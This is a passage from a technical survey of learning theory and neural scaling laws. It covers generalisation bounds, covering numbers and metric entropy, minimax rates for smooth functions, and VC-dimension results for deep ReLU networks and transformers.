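where z is the number of extra passes divided by the number of distinct tokens per weight. Five passes over 20 tokens per weight cost about 0.004 bits per byte, while five passes over one token per weight cost 0.09. In about a quarter of the repeated runs for which they could make the comparison, the final loss was higher than after a single pass over the same text. A formula that counts each repeated token as a fraction of a fresh one cannot represent this, because it never lets repetition do harm.

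Image classifiers are often trained for a hundred passes over their data, and the gap between their training and test error can be large. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, point out that when the training error reaches zero, the gap equals the test error, so splitting the test error into training error plus gap is uninformative. They instead split it into the test error of an otherwise identical network that sees fresh examples at every update, and the difference between the two networks' test errors.

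To measure this they generated about six million artificial images resembling a standard set of small photographs. One network trained on 50,000 of them for 100 passes and its twin on 5 million in a single pass. Their test errors stayed close, although the first network had a large generalisation gap and had seen a hundredth as many distinct images. For 500 randomly chosen network designs, the two errors were often within three percentage points of each other. (The error here is one minus the probability that the network gives to the right label.)

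The agreement holds only until the network has nearly fitted its training set, which Nakkiran and colleagues put at a training error of 1%. After that, the network trained on fresh data keeps improving and the other stops. On this account, a larger dataset helps because the network takes longer to fit it, and even for these image classifiers most of the test error reflects how fast the network learns from fresh data. The evidence comes from image classification, mostly with artificial images, so it supports the account less strongly for other tasks.

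### A class that grows with the data

The direction reverses when the theory has to follow the networks as they grow. For a network with P weights, the VC dimension is roughly proportional to P at a given depth, apart from logarithms. The standard bound on the gap is then proportional to

sqrt(P/n).

If developers increase P in proportion to n, the ratio and the bound both stay constant. Compute-optimal training of language models comes close to this case. Finzi and colleagues calculate about one weight for every 20 tokens at every scale, so sqrt(P/n) stays at about 0.22.

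Meanwhile the loss keeps falling. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, a network of 1 billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens has an excess loss of 0.71 nats per token. With 50 times as many weights and tokens, the excess loss is 0.18. Finzi and colleagues also argue that if the gap did not shrink at least as fast as the training shortfall, it would come to dominate the loss, which nobody has observed. In this comparison, networks improve faster than theory predicts.

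A sharper worst-case proof would not predict improvement if the VC dimension k grows in proportion to the sample size n. Even for data without noise, where the worst-case rate is the faster k/n, the worst-case error then stays constant, because for any learner some source of data is that hard. Predicting a falling error requires a theorem that takes account of the actual data or of which functions training reaches.

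Theory and measurement come closer when networks grow more slowly than the data. If P grows like n^q, the bound falls like n^(-(1−q)/2). Hestness and colleagues found that the best network size grew with q = 0.57 for images, 0.69 for words and 0.78 to 0.92 for characters, depending on the optimiser. The bound's exponents are then 0.21 for images, 0.16 for words and 0.11 to 0.04 for characters.

The measured top-1 test error for images fell faster than that, with an exponent of 0.31. The exponent for word models was only 0.066, but it isn't directly comparable to the bound, because it comes from a fit without a floor and the bound concerns a gap that vanishes in the long run. Moderate growth of the class is enough to lower the predicted exponent from 1/2 into the measured range, so the fixed-class exponent of 1/2 is a poor benchmark for networks that grow.

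### Smooth functions of many inputs

Another part of statistics does not fix a class of networks at all. It assumes only that the function to be learned is smooth, and asks how well any method can estimate it from noisy examples. Charles Stone found the answer in 1982. If the function has d inputs and smoothness s, which is roughly the number of derivatives it has, the best worst-case rate for the squared error is

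n^(-2s/(2s + d)).

The exponent approaches 1 for very smooth functions of few inputs and approaches 0 when the number of inputs, d, is large compared with the smoothness, s. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so with s = 2 the exponent is 0.0013, and halving the error would take more than 10^231 times as much data.

The cause is that examples are sparse in high-dimensional space. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, explains that the typical distance between neighbouring examples shrinks only like n^(-1/d), where d is the number of inputs. With 784 inputs, as in a small black-and-white image, a million examples reduce that distance by only about 2%. A method that assumes only that nearby inputs have similar outputs therefore gains almost nothing from them. Assuming more smoothness helps only if s, the number of derivatives, grows in proportion to d, which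 Favero considers implausible. To reach an exponent of 0.1 with 3,072 inputs, the function would need about 170 derivatives.

Real learning curves are far steeper than theory guarantees. In *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019) tested kernel methods, which predict by comparing a new input with stored examples using a fixed similarity function, the kernel. The exponent was about 0.4 on images of handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, and about 0.1 on small colour photographs. If we assume only that the output changes at a limited rate as the input changes, the guaranteed exponent is 1/d, where d is the number of inputs. This gives 0.0013 and 0.0003 for the two datasets.

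Another theorem predicts an exponent of 1/2, whatever the number of inputs, if the target belongs to the set of functions that the kernel represents most easily. The measured exponents of 0.4 and 0.1 are below this and above the earlier prediction, so Spigler and colleagues conclude that realistic tasks must satisfy conditions somewhere between those the two theories assume.

Stone's limit applies to deep networks too. Kohler (2025), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression*, proved that certain networks with more weights than examples, trained by gradient descent, come arbitrarily close to Stone's exponent for smooth functions. No method can improve on this rate for the hardest smooth functions, so networks that learn quickly from photographs must be learning functions with more structure than smoothness alone. The comparison is looser for text,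 because a sequence of words is not naturally a point in a continuous space.

### The level of a bound and its exponent

An exponent describes how fast a curve falls, but not how high it starts. Suppose a network's error is n^(-0.3) and a theorem bounds it by 10,000 × n^(-1/2). The bound falls faster, so its exponent suggests faster improvement than the network shows. But at 100 million examples the bound is still 100%, while the error is 0.4%. The two curves meet only at 10^20 examples, so the error is consistent with the bound up to that point.

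For real networks the difference in level is also very large. In the image classification experiments of Hestness and colleagues, even the best networks for the smallest datasets had at least 3.4 million weights. If we roughly assume that such a network's VC dimension equals its number of weights, and consider a yes-or-no task, the explicit VC bound quoted earlier drops below 100% at about 150 million images and limits the gap to ten percentage points at about 29 billion. The real classifiers, which distinguished 1,000 classes, began to follow their power law at about 25,000 images.

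Better bounds reduce the difference but do not eliminate it. Finzi and colleagues estimate that for a typical compute-optimal language model, their bound limits the gap between training and test loss to about 1.8 nats per token. That is well below the 11 nats of a random guess among 50,000 tokens, so the bound is not vacuous. But the training loss is only about 2 nats, so the bound guarantees a test loss of at most about 3.8 nats for a compressed version of the model. A loss of 3.8 nats corresponds to guessing among 45 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2 nats to guessing among seven.

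| Comparison | Theory | Networks in practice | Improvement compared with theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed class | exponent 1/2 or 1 | exponent usually below 1/2 | slower |
| Class growing in proportion to the data | bound stays flat | loss keeps falling | faster |
| Smooth function of thousands of inputs | exponent close to 0 | exponent well above 0 | faster |
| Images needed to train a classifier | about 150 million before the VC bound drops below 100% | about 25,000 before the error starts to follow its power law | far fewer examples needed |

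## Covering numbers and how their growth sets the exponent

Bounds for classifiers depend on the number of functions in a finite class, or on the number of labellings that an infinite class can produce on n points. Neither number suits functions with real-valued outputs, such as probabilities or temperatures, because an infinite class can contain infinitely many functions that differ by less than a billionth at every input, and each would count separately. Learning theorists therefore count functions only up to a tolerance ε. How fast this count grows as ε shrinks determines the exponent of the worst-case rate, including the exponent in Stone's rate for smooth functions.

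### Counting functions up to a tolerance

An ε-cover of a class of functions is a set of functions such that every function in the class lies within distance ε of at least one of them. The covering number N(ε) is the size of the smallest ε-cover. Its logarithm is the metric entropy, which goes back to work by Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Tikhomirov in the 1950s. In base 2, the entropy is the number of bits needed to specify a function in the class to within ε.

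The packing number M(ε) is the size of the largest set of functions in the class of which every two are more than ε apart. Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, give formal definitions of both numbers. They are closely related:

M(2ε) ≤ N(ε) ≤ M(ε).

The left inequality holds because no function can lie within ε of two others that are more than 2ε apart, so a cover needs a separate function for each member of the packing. The right one holds because a largest packing is also a cover, since any function farther than ε from every member could be added to the packing.

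The distance between two functions can be their largest difference at any input or their root-mean-square difference over typical inputs. The root-mean-square difference never exceeds the largest difference, so a cover that keeps the largest difference below ε also keeps the root-mean-square difference below ε.

In the simplest example, covering the interval from 0 to 1 to within 0.01 takes 50 points, because each point covers a stretch of length 0.02. Covering it to within 0.001 takes 500 points, and the entropy, which is the natural log of the number of points, rises from 3.9 to 6.2 nats.

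In P dimensions, a ball of radius ε has ε^P times the volume of a ball of radius 1. Covering the unit ball therefore takes at least (1/ε)^P balls of radius ε, and a similar volume comparison for packings shows that (1 + 2/ε)^P are enough. For P = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the entropy, which is the natural log of the number of balls needed, lies between 4,605 and 5,303 nats. Making ε ten times smaller adds only about 2.3 nats per dimension.

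A class of functions with P adjustable weights behaves in the same way. Let each weight lie between −1 and 1, and suppose that moving every weight by at most δ changes the output by at most Kδ. Rounding each weight to a grid with spacing 2ε/K then changes the output by at most ε. The grid offers about K/ε values for each weight, so the entropy is at most about

P ln(K/ε).

Ou and Bölcskei construct covers of networks by rounding weights in this way. K can be very large in a deep network, which raises the entropy but does not change its logarithmic dependence on ε.

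The entropy grows much faster for a class of functions that no finite list of weights can describe. One example is the class of functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that start at 0 and never change faster than their input, so that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |x − y|, which is called a Lipschitz condition. If we cut the interval into 1/ε pieces of length ε, there are 2^(1/ε) zigzag lines that start at 0 and have slope 1 or −1 on each piece.

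Every function in the class lies within ε of one of these zigzags. We can build that zigzag from left to right by choosing, on each piece, the direction that ends closer to the function. Two different zigzags are 2ε apart at the end of the first piece on which they differ, so no function can lie closer than ε to both. The covering number is therefore essentially 2^(1/ε), and the entropy is 0.69/ε. A tolerance of 0.1 requires 1,024 functions, one of 0.01 about 10^30 and one of 0.001 about 10^301. Making the tolerance ten times smaller multiplies the entropy by ten, whereas for the points on a line it added 2.3.

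Much the same construction works for smoother functions with more inputs. On a small cell of side h, a function with s bounded derivatives differs from a polynomial by an amount of order h^s. A tolerance of ε thus allows cells of side ε^(1/s), and a d-dimensional cube contains ε^(-d/s) of them. Each cell adds only a fixed number of choices, because the function's behaviour in the neighbouring cells already narrows the options. The entropy is therefore of order

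ε^(-d/s).

*Information-Theoretic Determination of Minimax Rates of Convergence* (Yang and Barron, 1999) collects results of this kind for many classes. Functions of one input with limited total rise and fall can jump, yet their entropy in root-mean-square distance is of order 1/ε, the same as for Lipschitz functions.

For all these classes, the entropy grows like ε^(-p) as the tolerance ε shrinks. For smooth functions with d inputs and s derivatives, p = d/s. Small colour photographs have 3,072 inputs, so p is 1,536 for functions with two derivatives, and halving ε multiplies the entropy by about 10^462.

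### Dudley's entropy integral

A cover reduces an infinite class to a finite one at the cost of a small error. Let the loss lie between 0 and 1, and take a cover in which every function's loss is within ε of some member's loss at every input. Replacing a function by that member changes its training loss and its test loss by at most ε each. The bound for finite classes then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every function at once,

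gap ≤ 2ε + sqrt(ln(2N(ε)/δ)/(2n)).

A smaller ε lowers the first term and raises the second. With entropy ε^(-p), the two terms are equal when ε is about n^(-1/(2+p)). For Lipschitz functions on an interval, p = 1 and the bound on the gap is of order n^(-1/3).

This is slower than necessary, because similar functions tend to fail on the same samples and the union bound again does not account for that. Dudley (1967), in *The sizes of compact subsets of Hilbert space*, studied random functions known as Gaussian processes. The entropy integral named after him corrects for this overlap through chaining, a method that uses covers at many scales.

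We can choose covers with tolerances 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. For each function f, let f_k be the nearest member of the cover with tolerance 2^(-k). Then f equals f_0 plus the corrections f_1 − f_0, f_2 − f_1 and so on, which shrink as k grows. We then apply the union bound to the corrections instead of the whole functions.

The correction f_k − f_(k−1) has a size of at most 3 × 2^(-k), because f lies within 2^(-k) of f_k and within twice that distance of f_(k−1). Its average over n examples therefore strays from its expected value by only about 2^(-k)/√n. At most N(2^(-k))² different corrections are possible at this step, one for each pair of cover members, and the union bound over them multiplies the deviation by about the square root of ln N(2^(-k)). The largest deviation at step k is therefore about

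2^(-k) × sqrt(ln N(2^(-k))/n).

Adding up the steps gives, apart from a constant, the area under the curve sqrt(ln N(ε)). If the chain stops at a tolerance α, the corrections left out cost at most about α, so

gap ≤ C × (α + (1/√n) × ∫ sqrt(ln N(ε)) dε), with the integral running from α to 1.

Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tsybakov (2013), in *Empirical entropy, minimax regret and minimax risk*, use the integral in this truncated form.

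With entropy ε^(-p), the integral is over ε^(-p/2), and its behaviour changes at p = 2:

- For p below 2, the area stays finite even when α goes to 0. It equals 2/(2 − p), so the gap is of order n^(-1/2). Lipschitz functions on an interval thus have a bound of order n^(-1/2) and not n^(-1/3).
- For p = 2, the area grows like ln(1/α), which adds a factor of ln n.
- For p above 2, the finest scales dominate and the area grows like α^(1−p/2). Choosing α to balance the two terms gives α = n^(-1/p), and the gap is of the same order.

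The exponent one half holds for many infinite classes, as long as their entropy grows more slowly than ε^(-2). If entropy grows as ε^(-p) with p > 2, the exponent falls to 1/p. At p = 4 and a million examples, n^(-1/p) is 0.032, while n^(-1/2) is 0.001.

For P bounded weights, ignoring the constant K, the integral is about 0.89 √P and the gap is of order sqrt(P/n), without the ln(n/P) factor that a single cover would leave. Chaining removes the logarithm from the VC bound in the same way. The integral gives only an upper bound, which can be too large, or even infinite, when a thin part of the class accounts for most of the cover.

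### The balance that sets the excess loss

Dudley's integral limits the gap for every function in the class. A good learner can often make its excess loss fall faster than that under a curved loss such as squared loss or log loss. The rate then comes from the equation

n ε² = ln N(ε).

In regression with normally distributed noise of variance 1, each example gives the value of an unknown function plus noise. If two candidate functions are ε apart in root-mean-square distance, n examples provide on average nε²/2 nats of evidence for the true one over the other. Picking the true function out of N(ε) candidates takes about ln N(ε) nats. The data can therefore distinguish functions only down to the ε at which nε²/2 and ln N(ε) are of the same order. The excess squared loss is then ε².

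Yang and Barron prove that this ε² is, up to a constant, the best possible worst-case rate. Their upper limit comes from a mixture. Every function in an ε-cover starts with the same weight, Bayes' rule updates the weights after each observation, and the weighted average of the functions predicts the next one. The cover member nearest to the truth starts with a share of 1/N(ε), so the total log loss of the mixture exceeds that member's by at most ln N(ε). The member itself falls short of the truth by at most nε² on average. The excess per observation is at most

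ln N(ε)/n + ε²,

which equals 2ε² at the balance point.

The proof of the lower bound uses packings and Fano's inequality, a result from information theory. It uses a packing so large that the data carry at most about half the information needed to identify one of its members. Any learner then picks the wrong member at least half the time, and a wrong pick means an error of order ε.

These results cover regression with normal noise and bounded functions, and density estimation under log loss when the densities stay between fixed positive limits. In both cases the entropy must grow at least as fast as some power of 1/ε.

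With entropy ε^(-p), the balance reads nε² = ε^(-p). Its solution is ε = n^(-1/(2+p)), so

excess loss ∝ n^(-2/(2+p)).

The tolerance is the same as in the bound from a single cover, but here the loss depends on its square.

Substituting p = d/s into the exponent 2/(2 + p) gives 2s/(2s + d), which is Stone's rate for smooth functions. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, writes the exponent as s/(2s + d) because he measures the error, not its square. He also shows that derivatives are harder to estimate, with exponent (s − m)/(2s + d) for a derivative of order m.

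For Lipschitz functions on an interval, solving nε² = 0.69/ε with n = 1,000 examples gives ε = 0.089 and an excess squared loss of roughly 0.008. With eight times as many examples, the loss falls to a quarter of that, 0.002, as the exponent 2/3 implies.

For a class with a fixed number of weights, the balance gives (P/n) ln(n/P), which is often too high by the logarithmic factor. Yang and Barron note that such classes need separate treatment. The equation counts the information needed to single out one function from the whole class, although the data soon rule out all but a small region around the truth. Covering a ball of radius 2ε with balls of radius ε takes a number of balls that depends on P but not on ε, so the relevant entropy is proportional to P and the excess loss to P/n. This agrees with the 1/(2n) in the coin example. Rakhlin and colleagues show that some classes with a finite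 VC dimension do require the logarithm.

| Function class | Metric entropy | Bound on the gap | Best worst-case excess squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bounded weights | P ln(1/ε) | (P/n)^(1/2) | P/n, for some classes with a logarithm |
| Lipschitz, 1 input | ε^(-1) | n^(-1/2) | n^(-2/3) |
| Lipschitz, 2 inputs | ε^(-2) | n^(-1/2) ln n | n^(-1/2) |
| Lipschitz, 4 inputs | ε^(-4) | n^(-1/4) | n^(-1/3) |
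| Two derivatives, 3,072 inputs | ε^(-1536) | n^(-0.0007) | n^(-0.0013) |

The entropy exponent does not always grow with the number of inputs. Yang and Barron consider weighted averages of single neurons, each of which applies a fixed S-shaped curve to a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights between −1 and 1. Averages of k well-chosen neurons approximate any function in this class with an error of order 1/√k, however many inputs there are. The entropy is therefore at most of order ε^(-2) ln(1/ε), and the excess squared loss can fall at least as fast as (ln n/n)^(1/2), even with 3,072 inputs.

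### When the faster rate applies

The exponent 2/(2 + p) assumes that the excess loss grows like the square of the distance from the best function. Squared loss and log loss have this curvature, but the absolute difference between prediction and outcome does not. In *Online Nonparametric Regression with General Loss Functions*, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015) found that, for learners that predict examples one at a time, curvature improves the rate only for classes below a certain complexity.

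The class must also contain the true function, a condition called being well specified. Otherwise, the learner's error is measured as excess risk, relative to the best function in the class. For squared loss, Rakhlin and colleagues found that the rate is n^(-2/(2+p)) in both cases when p is below 2. For larger p, their guarantee for a class that lacks the true function weakens to n^(-1/p), the same order as Dudley's bound on the gap.

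They also constructed a class for which the best achievable exponent is 1/(p − 1) when the true function lies outside the class. For p above 4, this is lower than 2/(2 + p), the exponent when the class contains the true function. At p = 5, the exponent is 0.29 if the class contains the true function, 0.25 in their example and 0.20 in the guarantee.

Even with a curved loss and the right class, the rate depends on the learner. Least squares, which picks the function with the lowest squared error on the training data, reaches the optimal rate for p below 2 if the class is convex. For p above 2, its worst-case error lies between n^(-2/(2+p)) and n^(-1/p), and both extremes occur (Kur and Rakhlin, 2021, *On the Minimal Error of Empirical Risk Minimization*).

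Learning curves for a single function class can have different exponents, depending on the learner and the target. For example, convex functions of eight inputs with bounded slopes have an entropy exponent of 4, so the best worst-case exponent is 1/3. Least squares achieves only 1/4 in the worst case, but about 1/2 when the true function consists of a few linear pieces.

Rakhlin and colleagues reach the optimal rate with a method that splits the data into three parts. They use the first to divide the class into cells around the members of a cover, the second to fit a least-squares function in each cell, and the third to combine these functions into a weighted average. Neural network training works quite differently, and no one has proved that it reaches this rate in general.

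### Data scaling laws derived from entropy

Two recent papers on transformers derive scaling laws from the same balance. Shi and Liao (2026), in *Learning Theory of Transformers*, start with functions of d inputs and smoothness s, where s is at most 1. They first prove that a transformer with two blocks of layers and about ε^(-d/s) weights can approximate any such function to within ε. Rounding arguments limit the entropy of this class of transformers to the number of weights times a logarithm. The network with the lowest training error then has an excess squared loss of at most order

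max(ε², ε^(-d/s) ln(1/ε)/n).

A larger network lowers ε² but raises the other term. The best compromise gives n^(-2s/(2s+d)) ln n, which is Stone's rate apart from the logarithm. The best number of weights is about n^(d/(2s+d)), so the theorem covers a class of networks that grows with the data. For Lipschitz functions of four inputs, the number of weights grows like n^(2/3) while the loss falls like n^(-1/3). The theorem applies to the network with the lowest training error and does not establish whether gradient descent finds it.

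In *Neural Scaling Laws of Transformer Operator Network*, Yan, Shi and colleagues (2026) apply the method to networks that map one function to another, for example the initial state of a fluid to its state a moment later. They assume the input functions have covering numbers like those of a low-dimensional space. The resulting exponent is 2/(2 + p), where p grows with the number of parameters that describe the input functions.

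They tested the prediction on Burgers' equation, which models a viscous fluid, and the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which models shallow-water waves, using 32 to 1,024 training functions. For each equation, they compared input families that have few parameters with families that have many.

| Equation | Parameters of the input functions | Fitted exponent | Highest exponent the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|
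| Burgers | 2 | 2.83 | 0.40 |
| Burgers | 8 | 2.51 | 0.18 |
| Korteweg–de Vries | 4 | 2.10 | 0.29 |
| Korteweg–de Vries | 8 | 1.47 | 0.18 |

The last column uses the fact that, for equations with one space dimension, p in the theorem is always larger than the number of parameters plus one. For each equation, the family with more parameters has the lower exponent, as predicted, but the fitted values are 7 to 14 times as high as the theorem's. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives an upper bound on the error for the hardest problem in a broad class, and these two equations are probably much easier. Yan and colleagues therefore do not treat their fitted exponents as estimates of the theoretical rate.

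In *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026) derive a power law in the amount of data for large language models and similar systems. In their analysis, the scaling exponents depend on the metric entropy of the class, the condition number of the loss function (a measure of how unevenly it curves) and how far the network's repeating blocks can stretch the distance between two inputs. They describe this as a partial answer to how the exponents can be predicted in advance. Calculating the exponents for a real model would require a value for the metric entropy of its class.

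### From a measured exponent back to an entropy

The formula also works in reverse. If β = 2/(2 + p), then

p = 2/β − 2.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.28 to their language models, which corresponds to p of about 5.1. The exponent of 0.37 from Besiroglu and colleagues corresponds to p of about 3.4. Halving the tolerance multiplies the entropy by about 35 when p is 5.1 and by about 11 when it is 3.4. Lipschitz functions of five inputs are about as rich as a class with p = 5.1. Both values of p are far below the 1,536 for smooth functions of small photographs. They are also above 2, so Dudley's integral would give a bound on the gap that falls more slowly than n^(-1/2).

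This calculation shows that the measured exponents are consistent with a class of moderate entropy, but it doesn't measure entropy.

The value of p depends heavily on both the formula and the choice of fit. If the class does not contain the true function, the guarantee n^(-1/p) gives p = 1/β, or about 3.6 and 2.7. Fits to language models that include a floor give exponents from 0.28 to 0.51, and the corresponding p ranges from 5.1 down to 1.9.

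Even if every condition held, β would only give a lower bound on p. A near-optimal learner's loss may fall faster on a particular data source than in the worst case, so an exponent of 0.28 would imply that p is at least 5.1. A learner that falls short of the optimal rate makes the estimate of p too high, because its loss falls more slowly than the class requires. The size of both effects is unknown for language models, whose β also combines the effect of more data with that of longer training.

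It is also unclear which class p would describe. A network with a fixed number of weights has entropy that grows only as ln(1/ε), so p cannot describe a single network. It would have to describe either the functions needed to predict text or the whole family of networks as they grow.

The growth of the networks provides a partly independent check. Shi and Liao argue that the best number of weights is proportional to n^q with q = p/(2 + p), so that β = 1 − q, apart from logarithms. The word models of Hestness and colleagues had q = 0.69, which gives β = 0.31 and p of about 4.5, inside the range of the later fits for language models. Their image classifiers had q = 0.57, which predicts β = 0.43, but the measured exponents were 0.31 for top-1 error and 0.35 for log loss. The word models' measured exponent of 0.066 cannot confirm the predicted 0.31, because it comes from a fit without a floor.

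## Covering numbers of whole network architectures

The rounding argument limits the entropy of a network with P weights to about P ln(K/ε), where K measures how sensitive the output is to the weights. The class could contain fewer different functions than this upper bound allows, but Ou and Bölcskei proved a lower bound of the same form for one standard design.

### Fully connected networks

The networks in their theorem have L layers of at most W neurons each. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant of its own. If the sum is positive the neuron passes it on, and otherwise it outputs zero, an operation called a rectified linear unit (ReLU). The inputs lie between 0 and 1, the network has a single output, and no weight or constant exceeds B in size, where B is at least 1. Such a network has up to about W²L weights. If W and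 L are at least 60 and ε is below 1/2, the entropy is, up to a constant factor,

W²L × ln((W+1)^L B^L / ε).

The proof of the upper bound rounds every weight to a multiple of a small step δ and follows the error through the layers. A neuron adds up as many as W errors from the previous layer, each multiplied by a weight of up to B. One layer can therefore multiply the error by about WB, and the ReLU never increases a difference. Each layer also adds a new rounding error of its own. After L layers the output has changed by at most

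L (W+1)^L B^(L−1) δ.

A step δ small enough to keep this below ε leaves about 2B/δ possible values for each weight, which gives the formula above.

For the lower bound, Ou and Bölcskei construct a packing from piecewise linear functions of a single input, whose pieces join at m equally spaced points. The height at each point can be chosen freely, so heights up to E give roughly (E/(εm))^m distinguishable functions. Half of the available layers can reproduce any such function exactly, with m proportional to W²L, as long as the heights are very small. The remaining layers multiply the heights by W raised to a power proportional to L. The entropy is thus the number of points, which is of order W²L, times the logarithm of the ratio of the amplified height to ε.

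### A worked count

Take W = 1,000, L = 60, B = 1 and ε = 0.01. The network has about 60 million weights. The logarithm is 60 × ln(1,001) + ln(100) ≈ 414.5 + 4.6 ≈ 419 nats per weight, or about 2.5 × 10^10 nats in total.

The tolerance accounts for only 4.6 of the 419 nats, and the rest comes from amplification. If all its weights are 1, this network can turn inputs between 0 and 1 into an output near 10^180. Keeping the output accurate to 0.01 for every possible weight setting requires a rounding step of about 10^(-184), or 612 bits per weight.

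At the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per weight, the network would train on 1.2 billion tokens. The entropy is then 21 nats per token, about twice the loss from guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens, so a guarantee based on this count is vacuous. Lowering the entropy to 0.1 nats per token would take about 250 billion tokens, or 4,200 per weight.

The theorem gives the growth rate of the entropy much more precisely than its size. Its constants are 30 in the upper bound and 1/92,160,000 in the lower bound, which put the entropy of this class between about 270 and 7.5 × 10^11 nats. Ou and Bölcskei chose these constants to keep the proof simple. Following the steps of the two proofs for this particular size narrows the range to between about 230,000 and 25 billion nats, but the upper bound is still about 100,000 times the lower bound.

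Computers usually store a weight in about 16 bits. At most 2^(16P) different networks with P such weights exist, so the logarithm of their number is at most 6.7 × 10^8 nats, about a thirty-eighth of the earlier figure. With 1.2 billion independent examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the bound for finite classes limits the generalisation gap to about 0.53. This bound is not vacuous, but it depends only on the number of weight bits per example, so enlarging the network and the data in proportion leaves it unchanged.

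The lower bound also limits how far one can shrink every network in the class. To reproduce every network of a given design exactly, smaller networks with the same limit on the weights would need at least a fixed fraction of the original number of weights. Approximating them with far fewer weights would require exponentially larger weights. Storing the weights at lower precision is also limited, because the bits per weight must grow in proportion to L ln W to keep the worst-case error constant. A particular trained network may still compress well, since these limits concern the hardest network in the class to compress.

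### The VC dimension of deep networks

If the weights can be arbitrarily large, so can the outputs, and no finite cover exists. The VC dimension remains finite for ReLU networks because it depends only on whether the output is positive. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, summarise fifty years of work on it. If each neuron outputs only 0 or 1, depending on whether its sum passes a threshold, the VC dimension is of order P ln P, whatever the depth. For ReLU networks Bartlett, Harvey, Liaw and Mehrabian showed in 2019 that it lies, up to constants, between

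PL ln(P/L) and PL ln P.

A deep ReLU network can therefore shatter many more points than it has weights. For the network in the example, PL ln P is about 6 × 10^10, within a factor of three of the entropy of 2.5 × 10^10 nats. The estimate that a classifier needs about 150 million images sets the VC dimension equal to the number of weights, so it understates how many images the theory requires.

The upper bound comes from dividing the space of weight settings into regions where, for each of N fixed inputs, every neuron stays either on or off. Within a region, the network's output for each input is therefore a polynomial in the weights. Hugh Warren proved in 1968 that m polynomials of degree D in P variables can produce at most about (mD/P)^P patterns of plus and minus signs. Applying this bound layer by layer shows that the logarithm of the total number of labellings is at most of order PL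 times a logarithm. Shattering the N inputs requires 2^N labellings, so N is also at most of this order.

### Transformers with hard attention

Input length could matter for a transformer because positions interact through attention, even though the network processes them all with the same weights. Attention computes a score for each available position and takes a weighted average of the information stored there. In softmax attention, the usual kind, each position's weight is proportional to the exponential of its score. Hard attention takes information only from the position with the highest score.

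Yang and colleagues proved that for hard-attention transformers with P weights, depth L and input length T, the VC dimension is at most of order

PL ln(TP),

and they constructed transformers that reach PL ln(TP/L). The upper bound uses the same division into regions, with extra boundaries where two positions have equal scores. Each attention head (one of several attention mechanisms working in parallel) adds about T³ comparisons per input, but only their logarithm enters the bound. With 60 million weights, lengthening the input from 1,000 tokens to a million raises ln(TP) from 24.8 to 31.7, an increase of 28%.

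The lower-bound construction lists every possible string of B labels in the input, where B is about log₂ T. The weights contain addresses in this list, and one attention step fetches the string at a given address. A single weight can hold L addresses as successive digits of a long number, and each layer reads one digit and shifts the number along. With 60 layers and an input of 1,025 tokens, roughly one weight is enough for 600 labels, but it needs about 660 bits of precision. A class of networks with P 16-bit weights cannot shatter more than 16P points, so deep networks cannot achieve the full factor of L on ordinary hardware.

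Yang and colleagues also considered chain-of-thought models, which write out intermediate steps before an answer. If each training example contains all T′ tokens of the steps, the number of examples needed is of order PL ln((T + T′)P) divided by the tolerated error rate, up to a logarithm of that error rate. No learning method can do much better in the worst case, where the intermediate steps are the same whatever the answer and so do not help the learner.

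### Why softmax attention is harder

The theorem covers only transformers with hard attention and without layer normalisation, a rescaling step that practical models use. The proof requires hard attention because with softmax attention the output contains exponentials of the weights and is no longer a polynomial, so Warren's theorem does not apply. Softmax can also simulate neurons with an S-shaped response, for which the VC dimension grows much faster with network size than for ReLU neurons.

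Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, bounded the VC dimension of softmax transformers using a theorem by Askold Khovanskii. The theorem limits how many separate pieces the solutions of equations can form when the equations combine polynomials and exponentials. The logarithm of that limit grows with the square of the number of exponentials. Attention computes one exponential for each pair of positions, or about T² for a sequence of length T, so the VC dimension of a transformer of fixed size is at most of order T⁴.

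Their lower bound is of order T. This is because a string of T zeros and ones has T + 1 possible counts of 1s, and a transformer can label each count yes or no in any combination if the numbers that mark each position are chosen to suit the labels.

The true growth is therefore between T and T⁴, compared with ln T for hard attention. With six symbols instead of two, the number of possible combinations of counts grows like T⁵, which is faster than the upper bound. Softmax transformers of a fixed size therefore cannot compute every yes-or-no function of those counts once the strings are long enough.

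Much of the difficulty disappears if the weights are bounded and the count allows a tolerance ε. *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* (2026) extends the rounding argument to softmax layers, using the fact that a small change in the scores changes the shares by a limited amount, regardless of the number of positions or the size of the scores. Shi and Liao use a similar argument for their small transformers. Both results are upper bounds. Good lower bounds are also scarce for deep networks that limit the total size of the weights rather than their number. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) still takes its lower bounds from two-layer networks.

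### Sparse weights and the rate n^(-1/2)

With a fixed number of bounded weights, the excess squared loss can fall like P/n. Golestaneh, Taheri and Lederer (2024), in *How Many Samples Are Needed to Train a Deep Neural Network?*, argue that n^(-1/2) is the correct rate for deep learning. They limit the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which is a form of sparsity because it forces most weights in a large network to be close to zero. They assume normally distributed inputs and noisy observations of a function that is itself a network in the class.

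They construct a packing whose logarithm is at least of order V² ln(d)/ε², where d is the number of inputs. V equals (v/L)^L, where v is the limit on the sum of the weights and L the number of hidden layers. The entropy exponent p is thus 2, and the balance between data and entropy gives an exponent of 2/(2 + 2) = 1/2. Fano's inequality turns the packing into a lower bound on the worst-case squared error of any method, which is of order

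V × sqrt(ln(d)/n).

Reaching a squared error of ε² then takes about 1/ε⁴ examples, whereas classical linear regression needs about 1/ε². Golestaneh and colleagues report regression and classification experiments that agree with the rate.

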